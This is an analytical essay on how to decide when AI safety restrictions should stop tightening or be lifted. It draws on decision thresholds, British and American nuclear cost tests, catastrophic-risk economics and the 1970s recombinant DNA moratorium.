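# Stopping rules for AI safety restrictions: how to decide that further tightening no longer pays

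## Why a safety restriction needs a rule for when to stop

A safety restriction on AI is a limit that a developer or government places on building, releasing or using a system because it might do harm. It can be a filter that blocks certain questions, a review before release, a delay or a ban. People tend to add such limits one step at a time, and they seldom write down what would make them stop adding limits or start removing them. A stopping rule is a stated condition for doing either. Its exit criterion is what someone must show before a restriction is removed. Whoever writes a stopping rule has to settle what to measure, who decides, and whether anyone besides the restricted company can check the result.

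The better a safety restriction works, the less a developer can learn from its clean record about whether it was needed. Suppose a developer has tightened the filter on a model four times, and nobody has used the model to cause a disaster. The filter may have prevented one, or it may never have been needed. Suppose also that a dangerous model without the filter would lead to a serious incident in any given year with probability 20%, and that the filter stops nine in ten of those incidents. With the filter on, the probability of a year without a serious incident is 98% if the model is dangerous and 100% if it isn't. Someone who starts at even odds that the model is dangerous should still put the probability at about 47% after five such years. Without the filter, five years with no serious incident would have lowered it to about 25%.

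Removing a safety filter to find out whether it is needed risks the harm it was meant to prevent. The economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both learning by doing, which is risky because the technology is irreversible, and learning by waiting, which delays benefits that people want soon. The paper also argues that the 2023 open letter in which prominent public figures asked for a pause on "giant AI experiments" was premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them taught a great deal. The lack of significant harm is some evidence about the models of those three years, but weaker evidence about the next, stronger model. It also cannot separate models that were harmless from models that their makers' safeguards kept harmless.

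### Tightening no further, loosening, lifting

Arguments about "ending" a restriction often conflate three decisions that need different evidence. To stop tightening, a regulator only has to find that the benefits of the next step don't justify its burdens, and existing limits stay in force. To loosen the restriction, the regulator has to find that a weaker limit would be enough. To lift it, the regulator has to accept having no limit at all, sometimes permanently. A government that restores access to a model on a company's servers can cut it off again a week later, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't take them back.

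The United States imposed, loosened and lifted a safety restriction in June 2026. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most powerful models of the AI company Anthropic. The order applied inside the country too and would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported, so the company switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls, about three weeks after imposing them, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That explanation is close to useless to an outsider as an exit criterion, because it includes no test and no level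 the model had to reach.

More such episodes are likely. The median expert in the May–June 2026 survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Some advocates of halting AI development would leave the plan for ending the halt until later. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls a bare halt "red-lighting" and approval of the next step "green-lighting". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, grants that a halt without an exit plan could be worth having if the danger is extreme enough. But he thinks governments are less likely to adopt one, and that if the halt fails to stop all development, the question of what to approve will quickly become urgent anyway.

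### Two ways to be wrong

A miss leaves a dangerous thing unrestricted, and a false alarm restricts a harmless one. Let p be the probability that the thing is dangerous, H the harm that a restriction avoids if it is, and C the cost of restricting it if it is harmless. Leaving it alone carries an expected loss of pH. Restricting it carries an expected loss of (1 − p)C. So restriction is the better bet when

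pH > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C/(C + H).

Medicine has used this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it with no further test available. Their threshold is one divided by one plus the ratio of the benefit of treating a sick patient to the harm of treating a healthy one. This equals C/(C + H), with C as the harm and H as the benefit. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which the harm of intervening on a patient without cancer is 5 and the benefit of intervening on one with cancer is 80, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

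The cut-off is much lower for catastrophes. If the harm is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm (H = 1,000C), the cut-off is 1/1,001, so a chance of danger of about one in a thousand is enough to justify a restriction. This arithmetic gives some support to the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to withhold protection against serious harm.

Experts' estimates of p might range from 0.0001 to 0.1. At 0.0001, the expected loss is 0.1C from not restricting and almost C from restricting, so restricting is about ten times worse. At 0.1, the losses are 100C and 0.9C, so not restricting is more than a hundred times worse. The experts can therefore all apply the rule correctly and still disagree about whether to restrict.

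Real estimates spread at least that far. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%, but these don't help much because he thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published expert polls. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a narrower event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For the period to 2030, the median expert estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, which puts the two estimates on opposite sides of the 0.001 (0.1%)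 cut-off.

Estimates of H and C are at least as uncertain as estimates of p. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people, the "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If H is 1,000C, even the sceptics are just above the cut-off and ought to favour restriction. If H is 500C, the cut-off rises to about 0.2% and the sceptics are well below it. These surveys also all concern AI as a whole, and the p that matters for one filter on one model is smaller and harder to estimate.

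RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The dispute over AI risk involves all three kinds of uncertainty.

### What the next step buys

The two-error rule gives a yes or a no, but most restrictions come in degrees. For these, the decision depends on how the marginal benefit, which is the extra risk reduction from one more step, compares with that step's added downside. Suppose a possible harm is 1,000 units and the starting risk is 1%, so the expected loss is 10 units. Each tightening step has a downside of 1 unit and halves the remaining risk.

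| Step | Risk after the step | Expected harm the step prevents | Cost of the step | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.625 | 1 | −0.375 |

Tightening should stop after step 3. Together, the four steps prevent 9.375 units of expected harm at a cost of 4, so anyone who judges the programme by its total will approve the fourth step, and perhaps a fifth, even though the fourth is not worth its cost.

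Carlsmith makes the same point about a halt to AI development, which advocates sometimes want to continue until there is a formal proof of safety or something near unanimity. He puts the risks during a year of delay at roughly 0.1% for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI and 0.75% for the average person's chance of dying. If safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would eliminate both risks, another year's delay is worth it when it cuts the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

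Deep uncertainty also makes this calculation unreliable. In the table's example, a starting risk of 0.01% justifies no steps, while one of 10% justifies six. RAND advises looking for policies that hold up across many plausible futures and planning how to adjust them as information arrives. One way to find such a policy is to choose the number of steps with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the loss from that choice and the loss from the best choice had the risk been known. This gives four steps for risks between 0.01% and 10%, and six for the 0% to 70% range of Kauk's researchers. The method therefore produces a decision without an agreed p, but people can still disagree about which estimates to include in the range.

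### When waiting is worth something

Some mistakes can't be undone, which is a reason for caution that the two-error rule leaves out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for land. Leaving a wilderness alone today keeps both choices open, because a developer can still build on it later but nobody can reverse the development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value of keeping both choices open, called the option value, as the expected payoff from choosing after the facts are in minus the payoff from choosing now on the basis of averages. The option value is never negative.

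If H is again 1,000C, a model with p = 0.0005 is at half the cut-off. The two-error rule favours release, with an expected loss of 0.5C against about C for a permanent restriction. But suppose that release is irreversible, that a year's delay adds a loss of 0.1C, and that a test at the end of the year will show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting is then better, with a total loss of 0.1C, because the test prevents both errors. Without the test, the choice is the same after a year, so waiting raises the total expected loss to 0.6C. That is worse than releasing the model immediately, even though release is still irreversible.

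Fisher states that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that uncertainty, irreversibility and learning are all required, and that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. The option value is also not always large. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, it mattered considerably less to the decision than getting the ordinary valuations right.

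Unlike the land example, AI gives a second reason to wait, because engineers can use the time to make the model safer. Suppose nobody learns anything during the year, but the danger halves. The expected loss is then 0.1C from the delay plus 0.25C from the remaining risk, which is less than the 0.5C expected without a delay. A second year removes another 0.125C of risk and adds another 0.1C of loss from delay, so it is still worthwhile. A third year would remove only 0.0625C of risk for the same 0.1C, so the delay should end after the second. Neither reason justifies a delay in which nobody learns anything or makes the model safer, however frightening the technology is.

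### Why restrictions drift

The people who apply a restriction have an incentive to restrict too much. A regulator who approves a product that then kills people will face victims, hearings and headlines, but one who blocks a harmless product will hear few complaints, since the people it would have helped rarely find out. Reasoning from these incentives, which must vary in strength between agencies, suggests that restrictions are easily tightened and seldom lifted. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that certain existing bans, including one concerning human genomes, will probably never end unless enforcing them becomes infeasible, and that there is a considerable chance of an indefinite de facto ban on AI development.

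Companies have the opposite incentive, to loosen restrictions. A developer that loosens a safeguard gains customers at once, while much of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. Carlsmith counts commercial and geopolitical pressure among the forces working against restraint. He also allows that the right safety standard may change if unapproved projects are catching up. That is reasonable, but companies can nearly always use it as an excuse because there is nearly always a rival. A regulator and a company can also each cite the same record of few or no incidents in support of their positions. This is why precommitment is appealing, since it fixes the rule before anyone knows whom it will inconvenience.

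The stopping rules written or proposed so far use one or more of five criteria. Under a cost criterion, tightening ends when the next step costs too much for the risk it removes. Under an evidence criterion, a limit stays in force until tests or a record of use show that a weaker one is safe enough. Under a time criterion, the restriction lapses or comes up for review on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. Under a competition criterion, a developer may relax its own limits when competitors proceed without them. Under a consent criterion, a ban stays in place until a named group, such as scientists or the public, agrees to end it.

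## Nuclear safety: legal limits on demanding more protection

A nuclear regulator can nearly always think of another wall, pump or filter that would make a reactor slightly safer. Britain and the United States both have legal rules that use a cost criterion to decide when the regulator should stop asking for more. They differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. A British operator has to show that a further measure isn't worth taking, while in the United States the regulator has to show that it is, at least for plants it has already licensed.

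### Gross disproportion

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway gave way. The law excused the mine's owner only if securing the road was not "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". A burden that merely outweighs the benefit is not enough. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still quotes this passage. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 put a duty of this kind on every employer, and regulators call it reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

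The test does not by itself settle which risks are too high at any price, or which are too small to bother with. After an inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE issued the first version in February 1988. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, extended the scheme to all industries. It has three bands, with these indicative limits on a person's annual risk of death:

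| Band | Workers | Public | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Lower the risk or stop the activity, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Keep adding measures until the next one's cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually no pressure to go further |

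In the middle band, someone has to put a price on safety. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values a prevented death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, or twice that if the death would be from cancer. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people. Removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from each of 100,000 people prevents one death on average, so £1,336,800 works out at about £13 per person.

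The operator may refuse a measure when its cost divided by its benefit is above a "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for the factor, but its nuclear inspectors start from up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. In terms of the two-error rule, a factor of 10 means multiplying the harm from a miss by ten before comparing it with the cost of a false alarm.

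### One measure that passes and one that fails

The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 others. The probability of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Multiplying the monetary value of these casualties by the annual probability and the 25 years gives an expected loss of £9,283. HSE thinks the company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times the expected loss, so it might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

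Now suppose the company can buy two measures at £30,000 each. A pressure-relief system would remove 90% of the risk, and a blast wall would then remove the rest.

| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Result at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief system | £8,355 | £30,000 | 3.6 | Required |
| Blast wall, added afterwards | £928 | £30,000 | 32.3 | Not required |
| Both, assessed as one package | £9,283 | £60,000 | 6.5 | Required |

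The blast wall fails on its own but passes as part of a package, like the fourth tightening step in the previous section's table. The wall also fails by a wide margin. HSE warns that inputs to these calculations can be off by a factor of three or more, and with errors that large, a ratio of 20 would not be compelling evidence that the company may stop. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, which uses a factor of 1, the company would buy neither measure.

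HSE counts only costs that fall on the operator. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report by a taskforce the prime minister appointed, points out that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, and that regulators can't take this into account in individual decisions. A similar rule for AI filters would count the developer's lost revenue but leave out the harm to users who needed an answer and didn't get one.

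### How the British stopping point moved

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) converted the one-in-a-million line into a radiation dose. It used the linear no-threshold model, under which every dose adds to the risk of fatal cancer in proportion to its size, at 5% per sievert. One in a million divided by 5% per sievert is 0.02 millisieverts (mSv), which became the "basic safety objective" for the yearly exposure of anyone living near a plant. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine. A transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly objective.

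Inspectors used the objective to decide when to stop asking for more protection, but an operator that had met it still had a legal duty to do more if that was reasonably practicable. Fingleton found that inspectors and operators had both come to treat the objective as a target, and that ALARP sometimes worked as a ratchet. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk from a given dose had hardly changed.

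Regulators also expect operators to follow "relevant good practice", and the newest plant can change what counts as good practice. When Hitachi GE sought approval for a boiling water reactor, some inspectors objected to how high it would lift spent fuel, citing a 30 cm limit from Sizewell B, a plant of a different design. One proposed alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the argument had taken a good deal of time and money. Operators often give in because they expect a dispute with the regulator to cost more than the extra equipment. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, however, disputed how much earthquake protection a new building needed, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

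These cases are suggestive, but Fingleton's taskforce selected them, and the government had asked it for faster delivery of nuclear projects. The taskforce did not publish its evidence, to protect the people who supplied it, so outsiders can't tell how typical the cases are.

Fingleton wanted the government to define tolerable risk itself, and to direct regulators to presume that any risk in the lowest band is already ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". He also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with ordinary proportionality. The courts are split on the gross disproportion test. Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statute in a 2011 Supreme Court case, but lawyers disagree over whether his remark is binding. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) says Fingleton's replacement test is substantively identical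 to one that Nail's own law firm, Burges Salmon, had submitted.

The UK government responded in March 2026 by promising to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to have a panel of experts report on tolerable risk by June. It kept the legal dose limits and the no-threshold model. In July, ONR (2026) proposed replacing the safety objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. For people living near a plant, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year.

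That is a clearer stopping rule, though the new number has a weaker basis than the old one. Under the no-threshold model, which still applies, 0.1 mSv implies an annual risk of 5 in a million, five times the boundary between "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable". ONR justifies the new number by the doses that occur around nuclear sites and by how accurately those doses can be measured. The regulator tightened the level in 2006 and proposed to loosen it in 2026, both times without a new estimate of how dangerous radiation is.

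The change is also late. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the definitions of risk were more than 90 days overdue and that only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations had made significant progress. ONR still planned to publish its final version by the end of the year. Stirling and Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, argue in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the whole programme relies on assumptions, plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper alternatives. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) asks how far the programme might reduce regulatory independence. This matters for stopping rules because a government that wants more reactors is now helping to decide how safe they must be.

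### The American backfit rule

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by imposing many new requirements on plants it had already licensed. In 1981, senior NRC managers who had interviewed the utilities warned that the pace of change might itself have become a safety problem. The agency had had a rule on changes to existing plants, known as backfits, since 1970, but had rarely applied it. In 1985 the NRC replaced it with a stricter version, 10 CFR 50.109, to make its demands more disciplined and predictable.

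Under the rule, the NRC may impose a backfit only if it finds a "substantial increase" in overall protection of the public or of national security, and only if that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The two tests are separate, so a cheap measure with a tiny benefit fails the first even when its benefit exceeds its cost.

The NRC needs no cost justification when a backfit brings a plant into compliance with its licence or existing rules, when the backfit is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the agency is defining or redefining what counts as adequate. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the 1985 rule because it seemed to let the NRC consider cost even when setting the level of adequate protection, which the Atomic Energy Act does not allow. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with the last two exemptions spelled out more clearly, and the court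 upheld it the next year.

To compare costs with benefits, the NRC uses a price per person-rem, a unit of collective dose. One person-rem is one person receiving 10 mSv, or ten people receiving 1 mSv each. The price was $1,000 from the 1970s and $2,000 from 1995, and has been $5,200 since 2022. The NRC got the last figure by multiplying a $9 million value for a prevented death by a risk of 0.00058 per person-rem. Multiplying HSE's value for a cancer death by the risk of 5% per sievert used in Britain gives about £1,300 per person-rem in 2003 prices, or £13,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. British law can therefore require more spending to prevent the same dose, even though the British value of life is lower.

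The rule has restrained the NRC, mostly in close cases. After Fukushima in 2011, NRC staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of some older reactors. The costs exceeded the benefits the staff could quantify, so they relied on qualitative arguments about extra layers of defence. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015. They also agreed in 2014 not to make plants move spent fuel out of their cooling pools sooner, after a staff analysis found the gain too small.

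The NRC bypassed the cost test for its largest demands after Fukushima. In March 2012 it issued three orders to operating plants. It classed emergency equipment and reliable vents as necessary for adequate protection, and it granted itself an administrative exemption from the backfit rule for new instruments in spent fuel pools. The NRC can also stretch the compliance exemption. In 2015 its staff used that exemption to demand changes at the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, which the agency had earlier approved. The owner, Exelon, appealed, and the NRC's top manager reversed the decision in 2016. An operator can therefore hold the agency to the rule if it is willing to argue with its regulator. These cases probably understate the rule's effect, since nobody can count the proposals that staff never wrote down because they expected them to fail.

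### What regulation adds to the cost of a reactor

Estimates of how much regulation has raised the cost of reactors vary widely. The physicist Bernard Cohen, an advocate of nuclear power, argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulatory ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of an American plant, beyond inflation. He compared plants from before and after the regulatory surge, so much of the increase he attributes to regulation may have had other causes.

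*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as engineering services and the supervision of labour. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. Labour productivity at recent plants was as much as 13 times lower than the industry's own estimates assumed. Some soft costs, such as paperwork and redoing welds, are themselves a response to regulation, so the study doesn't give a clean upper limit on regulation's share of the increase. I would be wary of any single percentage for that share.

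*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering and colleagues, 2016) found that costs fell in South Korea during decades when they rose steeply in the United States, so rising costs are not inherent in the technology. But South Korea also built the same designs repeatedly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of regulation from that of standardisation. The backfit rule had little chance to affect construction costs, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by 1985.

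### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

American radiation rules have long had a counterpart to ALARP. Operators must keep doses below a legal limit and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), considering cost and the state of technology. ALARA depends on the no-threshold model, since there is little reason to reduce a harmless dose. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon that model because it found that the evidence did not justify a change.

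In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed dose limits instead. The order gave the agency nine months to propose new rules and 18 to finish them. Trump said that the model lacks a sound scientific basis, that it leads regulators to guard against doses below natural background levels, and that minimising trivial risks ignores the risks of other energy sources. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own nuclear sites, acted sooner. E&E News reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright ended the department's use of ALARA in January 2026, citing the burden on nuclear energy and the scientific evidence.

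A fixed limit is the simplest stopping rule, because an operator below it has nothing more to prove. But it gives up cheap reductions below the limit that ALARA would have required. The order also overstated the scientific argument. Fingleton, who opposes excessive caution, notes that some critics believe radiation is safe below some threshold, but that the International Commission on Radiological Protection and the UK still regard the no-threshold model as the best tool available. Uncertainty about low doses supports spending less on reducing them, but it does not show that they are harmless.

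### Break-even analysis

Both countries' cost tests require a probability. When nobody has a credible one, American agencies can instead work out how large the avoided risk would have to be to justify the cost. The White House budget office recommended this "threshold" or break-even analysis in its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, for cases in which an agency can't quantify an important benefit.

Suppose that a backfit costs $10 million, that a severe accident would expose the public to 5 million person-rem, and that the reactor has 30 years left to run. At $5,200 per person-rem, the backfit has to avert about 1,920 person-rem for its health benefits to equal its cost. Dividing that by 5 million person-rem and by 30 years gives a break-even reduction in the accident's annual probability of about 1 in 78,000. Engineers who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on whether the backfit would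 reduce it by more than that.

The method is most common in counter-terrorism, where probabilities are especially hard to estimate. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied it to the increase in American domestic security spending after the attacks of September 2001, which had reached about $75 billion a year. They calculated that, to break even, the extra spending would have to prevent some 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square bombing of 2010, or more than four a day. Few people believe the threat is that large, so the result is useful even without an agreed probability. A defender of the spending could reply that it was meant to prevent rarer and much larger attacks, for which the break-even number is far lower.

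Break-even analysis settles a dispute only when the serious estimates are all above or all below the break-even point, and for AI they often aren't. The analysis also assumes that people agree on how bad the disaster would be and how much of the risk the measure removes.

### When the worst case dominates

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the calculation fails for some catastrophes because their expected loss has no finite value. Suppose that a loss of 1 unit has a probability of 1 in 10, and that each tenfold increase in the loss makes it only five times less likely. The expected losses are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The probabilities have a tail so "fat" that the rarest disasters dominate the total. If each tenfold increase instead made the loss twenty times less likely, the terms would be 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and their sum would never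 exceed 0.2.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how such a tail can come from ignorance alone. Let c be future consumption as a multiple of today's. In a standard model, an extra unit of future consumption is worth c^(−η), where η measures how quickly its value rises as people get poorer. How much society should give up now to secure that unit depends on the expected value of c^(−η). If the logarithm of c follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and variance s², the expected value is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. But if people have to infer the variance from limited data, the distribution becomes a Student-t, whose tails shrink much more slowly. As c approaches zero, the value of a unit then rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value is infinite and society should apparently give up almost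 everything today to protect the future.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He did not take the infinity literally, and made it finite with a cap based on the value of a statistical life, extended to civilisation as a whole. The recommended spending then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special assumptions. The probability distribution must have a fat enough tail, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as though the second assumption were true, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains. The same reasoning would also justify unlimited spending against asteroids or any other remote threat to civilisation. Nordhaus added that societies can learn and correct course,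 so a climate catastrophe requires both a bad outcome in the climate system and a failure of policy.

Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), objected that the shape of the tail matters less than Weitzman thought. If the loss has an upper bound, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more, depending on the rest of the distribution and on how much people dislike risk. He also noted that climate change competes with other potential catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and that a society can't spend half its income on each.

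Nordhaus and Pindyck argue fairly convincingly against the infinite answer, but even the finite answer that comes from capping the loss is awkward for a cost criterion, because it can change enormously with the cap and with the probability of the worst outcomes. Britain's disproportion factor is a modest correction by comparison. It multiplies the benefit of safety by at most about 10, while the estimates of danger from AI in the previous section's example differed by a factor of 1,000.

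Tolerability bands avoid some of this, because a regulator can declare a risk unacceptable without putting a monetary value on the harm. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies borrow such limits from other industries. For events that kill 1,000 people or more, it cites maximum tolerable frequencies from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year, with "broadly acceptable" levels generally a hundred times lower. It recommends that a government or industry body eventually standardise the thresholds, because a company that sets its own can pick a convenient one from a range that spans a factor of a million. Someone would still have to estimate the risk to compare it with the limit. A reactor operator can build much of that estimate from the recorded failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable record for the catastrophes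 that worry them most.

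## Recombinant DNA: a research moratorium that was lifted in steps

The biologists who asked for a pause on certain genetic experiments in 1974 also had no records of past failures to work from. They had just learned to cut a gene out of one species and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Researchers usually put the gene into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the gene whenever it divided. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene for antibiotic resistance, or one from a tumour virus, might spread from a laboratory worker to the public. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was. The pause lasted seven months, and the restrictions that replaced it were relaxed class by class until the early 1980s.

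### The letter and the vote

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already carry, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

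The signatories wanted the pause to last until researchers had "better evaluated" the hazards or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. This was a loose exit criterion, with no test, no acceptable level of risk and no one to decide whether it had been met. Their request for an international meeting in early 1975 was more useful because it gave the pause a review date. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

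About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Little had been learned about the hazard in that time. Two British microbiologists did present evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to think such results through. The meeting's main advance was a plan for "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

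On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over", and only four or five people opposed the full statement. They ended the pause because they expected they could contain the organisms, although most of the weakened strains did not exist yet. The next day, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

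### How a class of experiment moved down

The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each class to a level of containment. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. AI companies now do something similar when they require stronger safeguards for models that reach set levels of ability, called capability thresholds.

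Some classes of experiment could move to weaker containment given evidence about the DNA or the host. For example, cloning random fragments of monkey DNA, which might contain a hidden virus, required a moderate-risk laboratory, with safety cabinets and lower air pressure than the rooms outside, and a host bacterium shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Once a researcher had fully characterised a fragment, the work could continue in the same laboratory with ordinary host bacteria, or move to a low-risk laboratory with a safer host.

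The two kinds of containment can also substitute for each other. If one organism in 1,000 escapes and, independently, one in 1,000 could survive outside the laboratory, then one in a million does both. If the host were a thousand times less likely to survive, the laboratory could leak a thousand times more organisms without raising the overall risk.

NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 drew air inwards through the whole room. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment had three levels, from EK1 (ordinary K-12) to EK3. For EK2 and EK3, researchers altered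 the bacteria to need nutrients that are scarce in nature and to be vulnerable to sunlight and bile acids. They had to submit survival data for the committee's approval.

### Rules that nobody could revise

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, said they would change frequently but laid out no procedure for changing them. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he admits that they clearly needed revision within six months but then stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. Opponents of the research focused more on how NIH changed and administered the rules than on the rules themselves.

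The most important review was a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. The experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. They based this judgement on old and new information about the bacterium rather than one decisive experiment. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had not consulted more specialists in infection, who already knew how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic.

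NIH also paid for experiments on the risk itself. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues tested bare DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. The mean infective dose by injection was still only 0.001 to 0.0001 micrograms, but mice that ate micrograms of the DNA did not become infected. The feeding experiment was a fairly direct test of what might happen if a laboratory worker swallowed viral DNA, though it did not cover live bacteria carrying that DNA. The paper appeared in March 1979, after the first big relaxation, so the published results could support only later ones.

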